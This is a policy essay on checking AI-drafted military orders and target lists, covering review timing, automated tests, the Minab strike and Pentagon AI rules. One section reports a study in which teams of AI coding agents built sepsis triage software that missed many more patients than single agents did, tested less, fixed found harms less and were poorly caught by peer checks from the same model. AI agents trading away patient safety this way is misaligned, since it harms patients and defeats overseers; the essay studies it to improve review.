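| Final approval | 70 | 5%: 0.4 | 10%: 0.7 | 10%: 0.7 |
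| Refresh before execution | 40 | 90%: 3.6 | 5%: 0.2 | 10%: 0.4 |

A reviewer of source data can see each figure together with its date and origin. The best reviewer is a specialist, such as an engineer for a bridge or an imagery analyst for a building. In peacetime, the delay does almost no harm. In a crisis, a staff can't check thousands of records, and on the first day it doesn't yet know which ones matter. It should therefore check the sources again as soon as a plan starts to depend on them. For example, the capacity of a canal bridge becomes vital when planners decide to put the reserve in the wood beyond it. A ten-minute call to check it then is more useful than a day spent checking every bridge in the area.

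Mission analysis is the best place to find a missing task, because the staff still has the division's order open and nothing else relies on the task list yet. An officer could list the tasks in the order before looking at the AI draft, then compare the two lists. An hour's delay does little harm if the battalions have a warning order and can start work. The Fort Polk officers recommend using AI aggressively at this stage, with people validating the essential tasks and assumptions. That is reasonable as long as the validation includes a search for what the draft leaves out, because an omission does more damage at this step than at any other.

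When the commander chooses a COA, the alternatives are still available, so reviewers can ask what each one gives up. The Fort Polk officers leave building COAs to people because they think it requires imagination and a sense of acceptable risk. In the War on the Rocks article on headquarters staffing, by contrast, machines build COAs and officers question them. That works only while the officers have enough planning experience to know what to ask.

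Denzel thinks the scarcest resource in a headquarters is now "the willingness to say no". On this view, better review procedures can't make up for a commander who won't decide which objective matters most. Staffs should discard weak ideas early and show the commander where the remaining ones would fail. Rejecting plans also frees time for review. With ten drafts and five hours, reviewers have half an hour for each. If they spend five minutes on each draft and discard eight, they have just over two hours for each of the other two. A five-minute look could favour the best-written drafts, so the staff needs to give a reason for each rejection, such as reliance on a bridge that nobody has inspected.

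Orders production is the first stage at which all the parts of the plan come together. Some errors arise only then, such as an artillery barrage timed for when the reserve crosses the same ground, or a gap at the boundary with the next brigade. Officers from each section and from neighbouring units are the right people to look for these errors, with software to compare times and map references. Each hour of delay leaves the battalions an hour less to prepare, so the check should concentrate on how the parts fit together and leave the basic premises to earlier reviews.

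At final approval, one person, the commander, can look at the whole plan and refuse it. The commander is poorly placed to notice a wrong bridge capacity, but can judge whether the expected gain justifies the risk. The essay on AI targeting in War on the Rocks explains that, in British targeting, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. In its example, an enemy commander is a lawful target but is taking part in secret ceasefire talks. Earlier checks of the building or the weapon would not reveal that problem. The essay recommends that governments redesign oversight around such decisions, but warns that software may already have determined which options the commander sees. Someone therefore has to review how the list of options was made before the commander chooses from it.

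A refresh just before execution can catch changes that happened after every other review. The people with the newest information should do it, such as scouts, a drone crew or an analyst with that morning's image. A delay of even a few minutes can seriously harm the operation at this point, since an artillery strike may have to land before the tanks move. A refresh should check a few facts that could have changed and would stop the attack if they had. The person doing it also needs the authority to stop the attack or a direct line to someone who has it, and the officer with doubts in the Belgrade case had neither.

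### Which conclusions depend on the numbers

In the table, the best pair of reviews is mission analysis and orders production, which together save 17.9 if they miss errors independently. But if a wrong bridge capacity is twice as likely as the table assumes, the best pair includes a review of the source data. A headquarters planning from fresh surveys should therefore put its reviews in different places from one working from ten-year-old files.

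Other conclusions hold for a wide range of numbers. Checking the bridge's capacity at the source saves more than looking for the error in the finished order, as long as the source check catches more than 16 per cent of such errors. A call to the road authority should easily exceed that rate. The advantage would disappear only if the order showed the capacity and its date beside the route, which would itself be a simple improvement.

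Facts that change quickly need a late check, however carefully they were checked on the first day, and this conclusion is just as robust. Even if the enemy battery had only a 1 per cent chance of moving each hour, it would probably have moved within 69 hours, which is still before the attack.

When a second search of the same database can only repeat the first one's mistakes, it takes time without catching any errors, no matter how likely or serious those errors are. A commander who has time for one more check should use a different source.

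Neither early nor late review is always better. Faster drafting makes it easier to start again, which favours a thorough review of the whole plan near the end. It also produces more plans from each premise, which favours checking the premises first. A staff can get both benefits by confirming the few facts that all its plans share, letting the AI redraft freely, and then reading the chosen plan in full before the battalions begin to act on it.

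## Ways to check plans faster

A staff that reviews its plan only at the most useful points still needs hours to do it, and a staff running late will cut those hours first. Software can make the comparisons that need no judgment. Officers can also start checking sooner, check fewer things and divide the work differently.

### Testing for impossible plans

A program can find the lines in a plan that break a fixed limit, such as a truck's fuel capacity or a gun's range. The staff writes each limit as a rule and keeps a table of approved unit names, weights and speeds. The program then picks out the names and numbers in a draft, applies the rules and lists every line that breaks one. Suppose the brigade's order has the reserve tanks driving 15 kilometres at night without lights in 45 minutes, which means 20 kilometres an hour. If the staff's limit for tanks driving without lights is 10 kilometres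 an hour, the program flags the line and gives the shortest time the limit allows, an hour and a half.

Such a test could catch every kind of AI error that the Fort Polk officers list in Modern War Institute. A program can check unit names against the brigade's roster, control measures against the division's order, and the sequence of phase lines against the map. The section chiefs found these errors anyway, so the test would mainly have given them more time to look for errors that are harder to see. Military software already holds much of the necessary data. Maven, for example, compares strike options by time, distance and fuel, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS.

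These tests can't catch a wrong number that looks plausible. A rule that compares the tanks' 65 tonnes with the canal bridge's listed 80 will pass the route even if the listed figure is wrong. The tests also miss any limit that nobody wrote down, such as the effect of cloud on infrared weapons in the Air Force's second DASH experiment. If a language model picks out the numbers, it may skip some, so the program should also list the lines it could not test.

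### Keeping the source and date with each fact

The error about the canal bridge became hard to find when a green line replaced the figure of 80 tonnes and the date of the survey. To prevent this, the software can store each fact with its source, the date of the original observation and the name of whoever last confirmed it. Later products link to that record instead of copying the number, so anyone who clicks on the green line can see that the survey is ten years old. When an engineer corrects the record, the software can list every overlay, timetable and annex that used the old figure.

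Dates also let the staff set expiry times for facts. Suppose the staff wants at least a 90 per cent chance that a fact still holds. If an enemy battery has a 3 per cent chance of moving each hour, a sighting expires after about three and a half hours (ln 0.9/ln 0.97). If 2 per cent of buildings change use each year, a record of a building's use expires after about five years.

The date stamped on a fact has to be when somebody last looked at the thing it describes, because using the date a clerk last saved the record makes an old fact look new. The software should copy stamps directly from the record, because a language model that writes them may name a real document that doesn't contain the fact.

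Stamps also help investigators after a failure. The War on the Rocks essay on AI targeting points out that the inquiry into a mistaken 2021 American strike in Kabul could reconstruct what the analysts had seen and assumed. Investigators can't do that when nobody can trace how a system arrived at a target.

### Checking during drafting

Suppose a staff has to produce five annexes, one after another, and each takes an hour to draft and half an hour to review. If one reviewer waits for all five drafts, the work takes seven and a half hours. If the reviewer starts on each annex as soon as it is drafted, the work takes five and a half hours, with the same amount of checking.

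AI drafting shrinks this gain. If each annex takes six minutes to draft, starting review early cuts the total only from 3 hours to 2 hours 36 minutes, because review takes up most of the time. Five reviewers with one annex each would cut the total to an hour. A staff with fast drafting tools therefore saves more time by dividing up the review than by starting it early.

When reviewers split up the annexes, the main danger is that someone changes an annex after its reviewer has signed it off. The Fort Polk officers consider version control and "a single source of truth" to be conditions for using AI at all. Each signature should apply to one version and lapse when a fact the reviewer relied on changes. Five people who each read one annex will also miss conflicts between annexes, such as artillery fire planned for the road that the reserve is using, so somebody still has to read the whole order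 at the end.

### Choosing what gets a full review

A staff can grade each item by how much harm an error would do and whether the brigade could undo it in time. Officers then check every item where an error would be serious or irreversible, and a random sample of the rest. Suppose an order contains 300 items and each takes five minutes to check. Checking them all would take 25 hours. If 60 are critical and the staff samples 30 of the other 240, checking those 90 would take seven and a half hours.

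The sample will usually reveal widespread errors but not rare ones. If 24 of the 240 facts are wrong, a sample of 30 has a 97 per cent chance of including at least one of them. If only two are wrong, the chance is 23 per cent. When the staff find an error in the sample, they should trace its source and check everything else that came from it.

A minor fact can also become critical later, as the canal bridge's capacity did. The software should therefore raise a fact's grade as more of the plan comes to depend on it. If products link to their sources, it is easy to count how many depend on each fact.

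Before the strike on Minab, analysts updated mobile and high-threat sites first. If they had prioritized the records by how many civilians an error could kill, a fixed building in a town would have ranked much higher. Staff should always check every proposed target, not just a sample, because nobody can undo a strike.

### A second model or a red team

A red team looks for weaknesses in a plan so that the staff can fix them before the enemy finds them. An AI model can do part of this. The staff gives it the plan and the source documents, asks what could go wrong, and picks which of its questions deserve an officer's time. Those questions are useful even if the model can't answer them. At Fort Polk, the brigade's executive officer brought such questions to the meeting where the staff coordinated the plan. One was what would happen to the artillery plan if the main attack broke through thirty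 minutes early.

The War on the Rocks essay proposes a more ambitious check, in which an AI system constantly tests proposed targets against legal, ethical and strategic criteria. The essay concedes that questioning a machine's reasoning can use up the time the machine saved. A model can write 50 questions in a minute, but an officer who needs six minutes to answer each one would need five hours for all of them.

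Using a second model to check a plan adds little if it misses the same errors as the model that drafted it. If each model misses 20 per cent of errors, including 15 per cent that neither can detect, both will miss just over 15 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if they missed errors independently. Using a model from another developer may reduce this overlap, but not if both models read the same wrong route file.

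In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI agents keep each other safe. In one task, a team of agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One agent managed the project and eight wrote code, all using the same Claude model from the AI company Anthropic. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost to $1,000 a patient. It could not do both, so the agents had to decide how far to favour safety over cost.

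Teams using Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models tested, built programs that caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than a single agent's programs did. The test group had 28 sepsis patients, so the teams' programs missed about 17 more of them. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

Srinivasan and colleagues then tried three ways of having agents check each other's work: a separate checker for each coder, coders checking one another, and the manager checking everyone. None of these reliably closed the gap, even when the instructions told the checkers to look for safety problems in the whole system. This is a reason not to rely on copies of one model as a review board, although they did not test checkers from a different developer.

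### One named person for each product

Giving one agent responsibility worked better. In some runs, the manager appointed a coder as safety lead, responsible for the whole program and free to change any file. Across the five models, this raised the share of sepsis cases caught by about 26 points compared with an ordinary team. A written safety specification from the manager raised it by 15 points. Using both raised it by 32 points, and only this combination worked reliably across models.

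Telling every coder that it was personally responsible for safety did not reliably help, nor did requiring coders to report problems to the manager. Agents in ordinary teams tested the whole program less often than single agents did, and they were less likely to fix the harm they found. These differences statistically accounted for 84 per cent of the gap between teams and single agents on the sepsis task, but less of the gap on a second programming task, a news recommender. On consulting proposals, an independent ethics lead raised the scores of teams using an older model, Claude Opus 4.1, above those of a single agent.

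The Fort Polk officers want a named validator for each class of product, so that one officer is responsible for the fuel tables and another for the map overlays. They say AI should not write the commander's intent, choose the main operation or produce anything that needs the commander's authority unless a person explicitly validates it. They also say a unit should write these limits into its standing procedures before it needs them. The officers argue that a brigade without version control and named validators is "worse off than one that does not adopt at all", but they base this on one exercise, which had no brigade without these rules for comparison.

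The AI experiment only partly supports their advice. It measured how agents weighed safety against cost, so a lead could have improved the safety score just by making the program more cautious. A validator at Fort Polk, by contrast, has to find factual errors. Still, both cases suggest giving one person both the job of examining a problem and the power to fix it.

A validator with two hours to check twelve products has only ten minutes for each, and may sign them without checking them properly. There also needs to be one more person responsible for the whole order, as the safety lead was for the whole program, because otherwise nobody is responsible for conflicts between products.

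### Warnings that stop a plan

Before the Minab strike, commanders could dismiss the warnings about old records. Aydogan reports that one source told CNN "it was obviously old info".

A blocking warning, which users can't clear just by clicking "accept", keeps a target or plan from moving to the next step until somebody supplies what is missing, such as an image from the past week and the name of the analyst who looked at it.

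Hospitals have tested both kinds of warning. In a randomised trial published in the Archives of Internal Medicine in 2010, Brian Strom and colleagues studied a block on prescribing the blood thinner warfarin with an antibiotic that can make it dangerous. Clinicians dropped the combination in 57 per cent of cases with the block and 14 per cent without it. But the researchers stopped the trial early because the block had delayed treatment that four patients needed. A headquarters could face the same problem if a faulty warning held up artillery support for troops under attack.

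Too many warnings cause alarm fatigue, in which people stop paying attention because most alarms are false or trivial. A 2006 review by Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 per cent of drug-safety warnings. Suppose 20 of 1,000 target records are wrong, and warnings appear on 90 per cent of the wrong records and 10 per cent of the sound ones. Analysts would then see 116 warnings, 18 of them for real problems. At ten minutes each, the warnings would take about 19 hours to resolve, which five analysts could do in half a shift. If half of the sound records triggered a warning, there would be 508 warnings and 85 hours of work, and commanders would soon look for a way around the block.

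Warnings that block a plan should be rare and cover only serious, irreversible acts that rely on missing or expired evidence. Less serious problems can go on a list that reviewers work through later. Commanders need to be able to override a faulty block, but they should have to give a written reason.

### Planted errors

A headquarters can have good written procedures but reviewers who have stopped reading the plans. Airports address similar inattention among baggage screeners by projecting images of weapons onto the X-rays of real bags. The software shows the screener that the weapon was fake once they press the alarm, and a supervisor finds out if they miss it.

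Baggage screening is hard because people miss more targets when targets are rare, as Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues showed in Nature in 2005. Their volunteers searched for tools in cluttered images resembling X-rays of luggage. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one image in a hundred did. People who review a good AI tool's drafts face the same problem, since nearly every draft is sound. Planting errors in the drafts measures how much reviewers miss, and may also keep them alert by giving them something to find.

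One officer on a planning staff plants known errors in a draft and keeps a sealed list of them. Suppose the reviewers find eight of ten planted errors and 12 real ones. If real errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the draft originally had about 12/0.8 = 15 real errors, so about three remain. This estimate is rough because, with only ten planted errors, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44 to 97 per cent, which would leave between zero and 15 real errors. The staff should combine results from many drafts before judging its reviewers.

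A planted error that stays in the plan can kill people. The software should keep a clean copy and block publication of any version that still contains a planted error. Tests on target lists are safer when run on a separate copy that nobody can use to order a strike.

### Central Command's changes after Minab

Central Command has adopted several of these methods since the strike on the school. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report, describes dozens of changes to Maven by the command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag anomalies and inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building's use is military or civilian. The command has also added more publicly available data and tightened its rules for reviewing and refreshing planned targets before a strike.

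A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new checks have already caught some anomalies, the Los Angeles Times reports. It is hard to judge how well the checks work without knowing how many anomalies they caught, how many errors they missed, and how many false alarms they raised. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said the company built AI that "double checks more of the work outside the process that we own". Sankar also said that Bloomberg's reporting on overreliance on Maven was wrong and that human error probably caused the strike, according to Asianet Newsable's *PLTR Stock At Record High*.

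In the same interview, Sankar said that one person can now do in four hours what once took 50 people two weeks. With 40-hour weeks, that is a cut from 4,000 hours of work to four. If the figure is right, using 1 per cent of the saved hours for checks would allow about 40 hours of checking per job.

Maven can't correct the military's authoritative database, MIDB, however. If an analyst using Maven learns that a naval building is now a school, somebody still has to change the record in MIDB, or staff who use MIDB without Maven will still see a naval building. Each confirmed anomaly should therefore go to a named person to correct in MIDB by a deadline. That requires people who know the work. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once led Project Maven, described targeting as a moribund career field and said he could barely fill targeting posts in 2017, according to The Decoder's *The US military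 used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

Defense One (2026) reported in March that Maven already combined open-source data with Defense Intelligence Agency databases to generate targets. Catching errors this way depends on the software comparing the two for every target and on somebody acting on the differences. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts suggest an automatic comparison with services such as Google Maps. A school that had its own website might well have shown up in such a search.

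Public data can also be wrong. An anonymous account on X identified a quarry in Yemen as an underground Houthi base, and a reported American strike there days later killed eight people. Central Command denied choosing the target from those posts, according to 404 Media's *U.S. Denies Picking Bombing Targets From Random Twitter Accounts*. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* describes a case in which an AI system with access to intercepted communications and open-source data led analysts to believe that a Chinese commercial ship was carrying nuclear components to Iran, and American forces nearly boarded it. The article also warns that enemies may plant false data.

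The two kinds of mistake need different rules. If a public map shows a school at a target, the strike should wait until an analyst has checked, because the check takes minutes. But a public post that describes a quarry as a base should never be enough to approve a strike. An enemy could exploit the first rule by adding fake schools to a map, but that would mostly waste analysts' time.

Software could also run a detailed comparison of satellite images for every target before analysts review them, which would let analysts spend their time on the buildings that have changed. Former officials told Semafor that a person usually requested this comparison after noticing something odd about a target, so the check depended on someone noticing. 72news.ru, citing Bloomberg, reports that some defence officials and experts privately warn that the chance of another Minab remains high even with the new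 checks.

### A 24-hour brigade plan

The brigade defending the river bridge can combine most of these methods. In the schedule below, the timing of the warning order and the draft order follows the exercise at Fort Polk, but the lengths of the checks are illustrative.

| Hour | Check | Who or what does it | Work by people | Delay to the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Names and times in the warning order | A program in seconds, then one officer | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
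| 1–4 | Task list written from the division's order, then compared with the AI draft | Plans officer | 75 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 7 | Capacity of the canal bridge | Engineer, by phone | 10 minutes | None |
| 11 | The three hardest questions from a second model about the COAs | A model in about a minute, then eight officers | 2 hours 40 minutes | 20 minutes |
| 13 | Hard limits in the draft order | A program in seconds, then two officers to correct errors | 40 minutes | 20 minutes |
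| 13–15 | Annexes and the 60 critical facts | Six section chiefs at once | 9 hours | 90 minutes |
| 13–15 | Random sample of 30 minor facts | Two other officers | 2 hours 30 minutes | None |
| 15 | Whole order against those of the division and neighbouring brigades | Three officers | 3 hours | 60 minutes |

The automatic checks take a minute or two in total. People do more than 19 hours of checking, but they work in parallel and do some of it during drafting, so it delays the order by only 3 hours 35 minutes. The checks end just before hour 16, which leaves about eight hours for corrections, a second run of the automatic tests and the commander's approval. If little needs correcting, the brigade can issue the order at hour 18 and give its battalions six extra hours.

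The call about the canal bridge is the quickest check a person makes and may matter most. The engineer calls at hour 7, when the staff first considers putting the reserve in the wood. If the road authority reports the flood damage, the staff moves the reserve to the near side of the canal before the wargame. If nobody answers, the engineer has four hours to drive out and inspect the bridge before the commander compares the plans.

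The brigade should also practise this schedule without its AI tools, since the Fort Polk officers expect connections to fail in war. Comparing 300 names and numbers by hand at a minute each would take six officers 50 minutes. Writing the order by hand could take most of the eight spare hours, so the staff would have to decide in advance which checks to keep.

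## Who decides how much review is required

The brigade can plan which checks to keep when its tools fail, but people far above it decide how many reviewers it has and how soon its division expects an order. In the US armed forces, the Pentagon's civilian leaders set most of the policy and commanders decide how to apply it. The law sets a minimum amount of review for attacks. Suppliers and Congress also have some influence.

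### The AI Acceleration Strategy

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, who now uses the title Secretary of War, issued the strategy on 9 January 2026. In it, the Department of War (2026) describes military AI as a race and tells senior leaders to accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The strategy does not define alignment, which usually means how closely an AI system's behaviour matches what people intend. The Navy has adopted the same trade-off in its own AI strategy, according to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*.

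The strategy lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, along with slow contracting and limits on data sharing. A monthly Barrier Removal Board can waive any requirement not set by statute. A check found only in a Pentagon manual is therefore much easier to remove than one Congress has written into law. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying that the department now treats such barriers as "operational risks".

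The department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, gave its reasons to a House subcommittee in May. In *Written Statement for the Record*, Stanley (2026) said the Pentagon used to keep soldiers away from the people who built their software, and that the products were too often obsolete when they arrived. He credited Maven and a related data platform with cutting targeting timelines in the war with Iran "from days into seconds". He later said the time needed to synchronise targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours, though he may have meant a different part of the process. The statement contains no error rates and does not mention the school in Minab.

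Part of this argument is sound, because slow procurement can also kill people. The replacement for the military's old target database is years late, and an outdated record in that database led to the strike on the school. But a delay in replacing a faulty database has very different effects from waiting for an analyst to check a building, and a general rule in favour of speed does not distinguish between them.

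The strategy's reporting rules also affect how much people check. Seven lead projects must report their deployment speed and cycle times every month, and future funding will depend mainly on how much people use a system and on its "mission impact". Suppose a tool drafts a target list in one hour and reviewers spend three more on it. Dropping the review would cut the cycle time by 75 per cent, and the reduction would appear in the next monthly report. If the review caught one serious error in every 200 lists, and the headquarters produces 20 lists a month, the first bad list would get through after about ten months on average, when the project may have a different leader.

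Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* criticizes the department for measuring success by the rate of adoption instead of reliability. This is slightly overstated, because a measure of mission impact could include errors. But the strategy does not define mission impact or call for anyone to report how many errors reviewers catch or miss.

Exercises that make no meaningful use of AI will also face a funding review. A brigade that wants to practise planning without its AI tools would be wise to do so as part of a larger exercise.

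### Agent Network

Agent Network, the strategy's project for battle management and decision support, launched in June 2026 and is meant to cover everything from campaign planning to strikes. According to the Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, AI agents will continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options "within seconds". Palantir and a smaller company, Lumbra, supply the main technology. MeriTalk's *DOD Launches Agent Network for AI-Enabled Battle Management* adds that the agents will recommend courses of action, and that the first uses include predictive targeting.

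The department says the network does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. That statement does not specify how long a reviewer will have for each option or whether the option will show the date of the intelligence behind it. In the announcement, the department promises rigorous testing and oversight but does not name the testers.

Keeping track of agents may be hard in any case. A defence intelligence security official outside the programme described it as a major challenge, and Washington Technology's *Agentic-AI tools aims to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026) reports that governing all of them will be nearly impossible. According to Stanley, the department had already deployed more than 60,000 agents on its general AI platform by May, including some that give guidance on the law of armed conflict.

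The department could feasibly give every agent a light check. Spending one hour a year on each of 60,000 agents would take about 30 full-time staff. But under the strategy, the department also aims to put new commercial models into service within 30 days of their release, and a new model can make different mistakes from the old one. Checking every agent for an hour each month would take about 360 staff. The department could reduce that number by checking the agents that affect targets and orders before those that fill in forms.

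### The directive on autonomous weapons

The Pentagon's best-known rules on machines and force are in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also requires realistic testing and data sources that the relevant staff can audit. For most new autonomous weapons, three senior officials must approve development, and a slightly different group of three must approve the finished weapon before troops receive it.

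The directive does not apply to autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems", so most planning software falls outside it. A drone that finds a warehouse, selects it as a target and attacks without an operator confirming the strike needs both senior approvals. If software picks the same warehouse and an officer approves the choice and fires a missile, the directive covers the missile but not the software. A wrong choice puts the people inside at similar risk in either case.

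The boundary is less clear when software passes targets directly to a weapon. Lawyers might then treat the software and the weapon as one semi-autonomous weapon system, and the directive's testing rules would apply. But the directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review if they have no autonomous mode.

The exclusion has a reasonable defence. Three of the Pentagon's most senior officials can't review every program that sorts intelligence or drafts an order, and a bad draft harms nobody if a person corrects it. But this defence depends on someone making the correction, which the directive does not require for planning products.

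The directive may be changing. In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by early September, and to review it every year. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. Commentators disagree about the memorandum's direction. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) presents it as a shift from cautious governance to speed of adoption, while Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, sees the government taking a more cautious stance. An annual review could support either faster adoption or more caution. Extending the audit rule to targeting software would be a modest change, and it would help reviewers by showing them how old a record is.

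The Pentagon already has a stricter rule for AI-written code. Under an instruction that took effect on 8 September, its software teams must treat such code as unverified, and a person must approve changes that affect safety or security. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* reports that teams must also record which models and versions they used. The instruction does not cover the orders or target lists that staffs write with AI. The officers at Fort Polk chose to treat every AI draft as unverified.

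### Optional vetting and cuts to civilian protection

The targeting manual that the Pentagon revised in April 2026 still leaves vetting to the discretion of the commander, who is also under pressure to produce targets quickly. If vetting delays the list, the commander's superiors will notice at once, but few people will ever learn of a mistake that vetting prevented.

The Pentagon could change this incentive by requiring vetting for fixed buildings with old records unless someone gives a written reason to skip it. It already uses a similar rule to speed up drone defence. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that officials who reject a request to use counter-drone equipment must give a signed explanation.

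NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a syndicated Bloomberg article, reports that a new chapter in the revised manual foresees systems in which AI initiates actions and people monitor them, and says future wars may require fully autonomous systems. The manual also says that forces should avoid relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight, and that commanders are responsible whatever tool they use. The Joint Staff says the revision took several years and puts more emphasis on reducing civilian harm.

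Most of the staff who worked to prevent civilian harm have gone. The Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme, launched in 2022, was meant to place specialists in targeting teams and map where civilians were before an attack. Congress required a centre for this work the same year. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended the programme in 2025 and lowered the level of authority needed to use lethal force. Current and former staff told ProPublica that the protection mission had shrunk by about 90 per cent by the time of the Minab strike. In May, the Pentagon's inspector general described the department's civilian protection efforts as largely "inactive" and said its leaders had withheld access to the tools that track them.

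Hegseth has argued that such guardrails hinder combat forces. Former staff describe the cuts as part of the emphasis on "lethality". The department has not publicly explained why it expects fewer specialists to produce better decisions. A spokesperson declined to answer questions about a letter from ten Democratic lawmakers because the department would reply to the lawmakers directly.

The programme's defenders disagree about how much difference it would have made. Allam reports that current and former officials think it would almost certainly have reduced civilian deaths over the previous year. Others told ProPublica that nobody can know whether a stronger team would have prevented the deaths in Iran and Yemen. The second view is easier to defend for any single strike. Still, the specialists' job was to look for civilians, which nobody else in a busy targeting cell was likely to put first,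 and they had no quota of targets to meet.

### The legal duty to take precautions

Even when a particular form of vetting is optional, a commander still has to verify the target in some feasible way. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States never joined the protocol, but Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* describes the rule as customary law, which also binds states that have not joined.

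What is feasible depends on the circumstances, including the time and resources available. A crew with ten seconds to stop a missile can check very little. Just Security argues that planners must at least use reasonably current data, and that relying on a record many years old for a fixed building is hard to justify when public satellite images show that the building has become a school.

Under the American view of the law, commanders also meet their obligation if they reasonably and in good faith believe that a target is lawful, even if they turn out to be wrong. Otherwise, they would be at fault for things that nobody could have known. The difficulty is in judging what is reasonable. A belief based on a record marked out of date is less reasonable than the same belief based on yesterday's image.

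Faster machines make more checks feasible. Suppose software needs five seconds to compare a target record with recent images and public maps. It could check 1,000 records in 83 minutes. If it flagged 5 per cent of them and an analyst spent ten minutes on each flag, the analyst's work would take a little over eight hours. A commander with weeks to prepare could hardly claim that there was no time for this. The Pentagon's revised manual says that AI may quickly compare data from several sources to test whether it is true.

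The duty has always depended on what a force can do. A unit with a drone overhead, for example, can look at a building again when a unit without one may be unable to. Holding a force with good software to a higher standard than a force without it follows the same principle. One objection is that this punishes the force that invested in checking, but the incentive to avoid buying checking software is weak when the same systems help to find targets.

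The attacker often sets the timetable. If a commander adds 900 targets to the first night's list, each one gets less attention, and the lack of time seems to come from the battle rather than from the commander's choice. Surprise has military value, so the law can't require a force to wait until every doubt is gone. But it makes sense to give less weight to a deadline as a reason for limited review if planners chose it weeks earlier than if the enemy imposed it.

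A software check that finds nothing wrong is weak evidence if the software misses half of the converted schools, and a commander who doesn't know the miss rate can't tell how much to rely on the check. Just Security argues that people can't delegate legal responsibility for verification to an algorithm. Targeting officers, military lawyers and the commander each bear part of that responsibility, even when the wrong label came from an intelligence agency.

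Few of them are likely to be punished for an honest error. A war crime usually requires intent and knowledge, and someone who mistakes a school for a naval building has neither. Just Security considers dereliction of duty under US military law a more realistic charge, because negligence is enough. But that offence applies only to people in uniform. The officer who failed to update a record could face a court martial, while a civilian official who demanded faster lists or an engineer who built the software could not.

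### What suppliers control

After Minab, Palantir denied responsibility for the underlying data. That division of labour is common in software. Palantir can test whether Maven copies a label correctly, an AI company can test whether its model summarises the record correctly, and the intelligence agency can check that the record matches the last report it entered. But all of these tests can pass even when the building is actually a school. Somebody also has to test the combined system, and the military is best placed to do it because only it has both the records and the staff who use them.

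Suppliers also shape expectations of how much people should do. Scale AI, which builds the Thunderforge planning tools, wants agents to run thousands of simulations overnight so that planners can test their assumptions. In *Securing America's Decision Advantage*, Tadross and Jonker (2026) describe a move from people "in the loop" to people "on the loop". "In the loop" usually means that a person approves each action, and "on the loop" that a person supervises a process that continues unless they step in.

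They argue that American war plans take two years to write and are often obsolete by the time they are printed, while a war with China might allow less than two days to plan. But the two-year plans are deliberate plans, and staffs already write crisis orders in a day or so. Overnight simulations could still be a valuable check on both, as long as someone examines the simulations' assumptions.

Anthropic has asked for limits on the use of its models, which run on the Pentagon's classified networks and which US forces used in the operations against Iran. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says the technology is not yet reliable enough for "fully autonomous weapons" and that people should make the final decision to use force. The company fell out with the Pentagon over this. Requiring a person to make the final decision would still allow a model to draft a plan or rank targets, and even a hurried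 approval would meet the requirement.

The department holds that suppliers should not restrict lawful military use at all. The January strategy requires AI contracts to permit "any lawful use". NSPM-11 went further, although accounts of it differ. Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026) says the memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with companies that wish to limit government use, while MeriTalk says agencies may end them if a company repeatedly acts against the policy. Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* describes the rule as mandatory and as largely a response to the Pentagon's legal battle with Anthropic. By June, the dispute had reached the courts and the government had made its position policy for other suppliers.

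The Pentagon has a serious point. Elected governments answer for wars, and voters never gave companies the power to withdraw permission in the middle of an operation. But suppliers often know the most about where their products fail. Setting limits based on that knowledge can be engineering advice rather than interference, as when a crane maker sets a maximum load. A contract could let the military decide how to use a model and still require the company to disclose known error rates. It could also require the military to test the model on its own planning work before relying on it.

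### Congress and international rules

Congress has asked questions about these decisions but has changed little. At the hearing on 16 September 2026, before the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* panel, witnesses doubted that human approval guarantees control. The commission cannot write legislation. Its witnesses came from rights groups, research institutes and a university, and nobody from the Pentagon was there to explain how commanders use the software. The hearing notice did name decision support systems, which debates about autonomous weapons often leave out.

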